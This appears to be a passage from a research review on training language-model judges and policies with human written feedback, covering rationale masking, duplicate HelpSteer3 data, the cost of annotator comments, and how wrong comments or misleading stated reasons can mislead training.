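Rationales help when deciding what to look for is hard, but reduce accuracy somewhat when the criterion is obvious and the judge only has to apply it carefully. Without masking, the gains and losses cancel out. Masking the opposite end or random tokens gave lower averages than no masking, so which end is masked seems to matter. However, 70% was the best of four settings on these same benchmarks, so the result is probably slightly inflated.

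The judge learns directly from annotators' written feedback, but a policy trained on the judge's verdicts would receive only numerical rewards. Hong and colleagues didn't train such a policy. They had each judge choose the best of eight pieces of creative writing in a knockout tournament, and Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winners with a reference text. It preferred the winners 63.2% of the time when the judge was trained on written feedback, and 55.6% when the judge was trained on verdicts.

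Hong and colleagues also found that, after basic filtering, about 35% of the rows in the HelpSteer3 preference data were exact duplicates, and about 918 of the 1,553 validation examples also appeared in the training set. They removed them. Results on the standard split, including other judges' HelpSteer3 scores, may therefore be too high, although this shouldn't favour one training method over another when both use the same data.

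### What comments cost and how they mislead

Human comments are expensive. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on data and human evaluations for a single summarisation task, and NVIDIA needed several people per response. The largest gains came from experiments on puzzles, in which models wrote the comments. When people wrote them, the improvements over a comparable method without comments were mostly a few percentage points. Annotators' comments may add only that much, or the tasks may have been ones where ordinary annotators could offer little that a model hadn't already learned. None of these studies tested comments from senior specialists on work in their own field.

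People also write comments that are wrong. NVIDIA's researchers noticed that when one annotator found a response only slightly helpful and four found it perfect, the dissenter was usually wrong. They kept the three comments whose ratings agreed most and dropped cases where even those conflicted. This seems sensible for general questions, but in the ibuprofen case the dissenter could be the only annotator who knows about the interaction, and the filter would then delete the most valuable comment.

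Early in NVIDIA's project, many editors ignored the comments and changed what they personally disliked, often by cutting text, which is less work than adding it. NVIDIA sent those tasks back. It then had a language model check each editor's summary of changes and removed any comment the edit hadn't addressed.

A wrong comment does more damage if the model follows it, and Tayal and colleagues cite evidence that models shown critiques during training may learn to follow them indiscriminately. The damage also depends on whether anything else checks the revised answer. Suppose a clinician mistakenly writes that the kidney warning is unnecessary and should be removed. In Scheurer and colleagues' procedure, the selection step favours the version that best follows the comment, so the policy would train on an answer without the warning. In Song and colleagues' self-distillation, the same rewrite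 would earn a low reward if the reward covered drug interactions. Their other method has no such protection, because it trains the policy to predict the mistaken comment word for word.

Stated reasons can mislead judges in a different way. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba give the bonus only when the judge's choice matches the label, so a judge earns no credit for reasons that led to the wrong answer. But if the clinician chose B for its warning and then wrote that she liked its brevity, the label is right but the reason is misleading, and a judge that chooses B earns the bonus for praising brevity. The nine experts' criteria also seem to have misled a model. Developers can look for this problem by asking some annotators to mark the deciding passage before they choose, then checking whether their later explanation mentions it.
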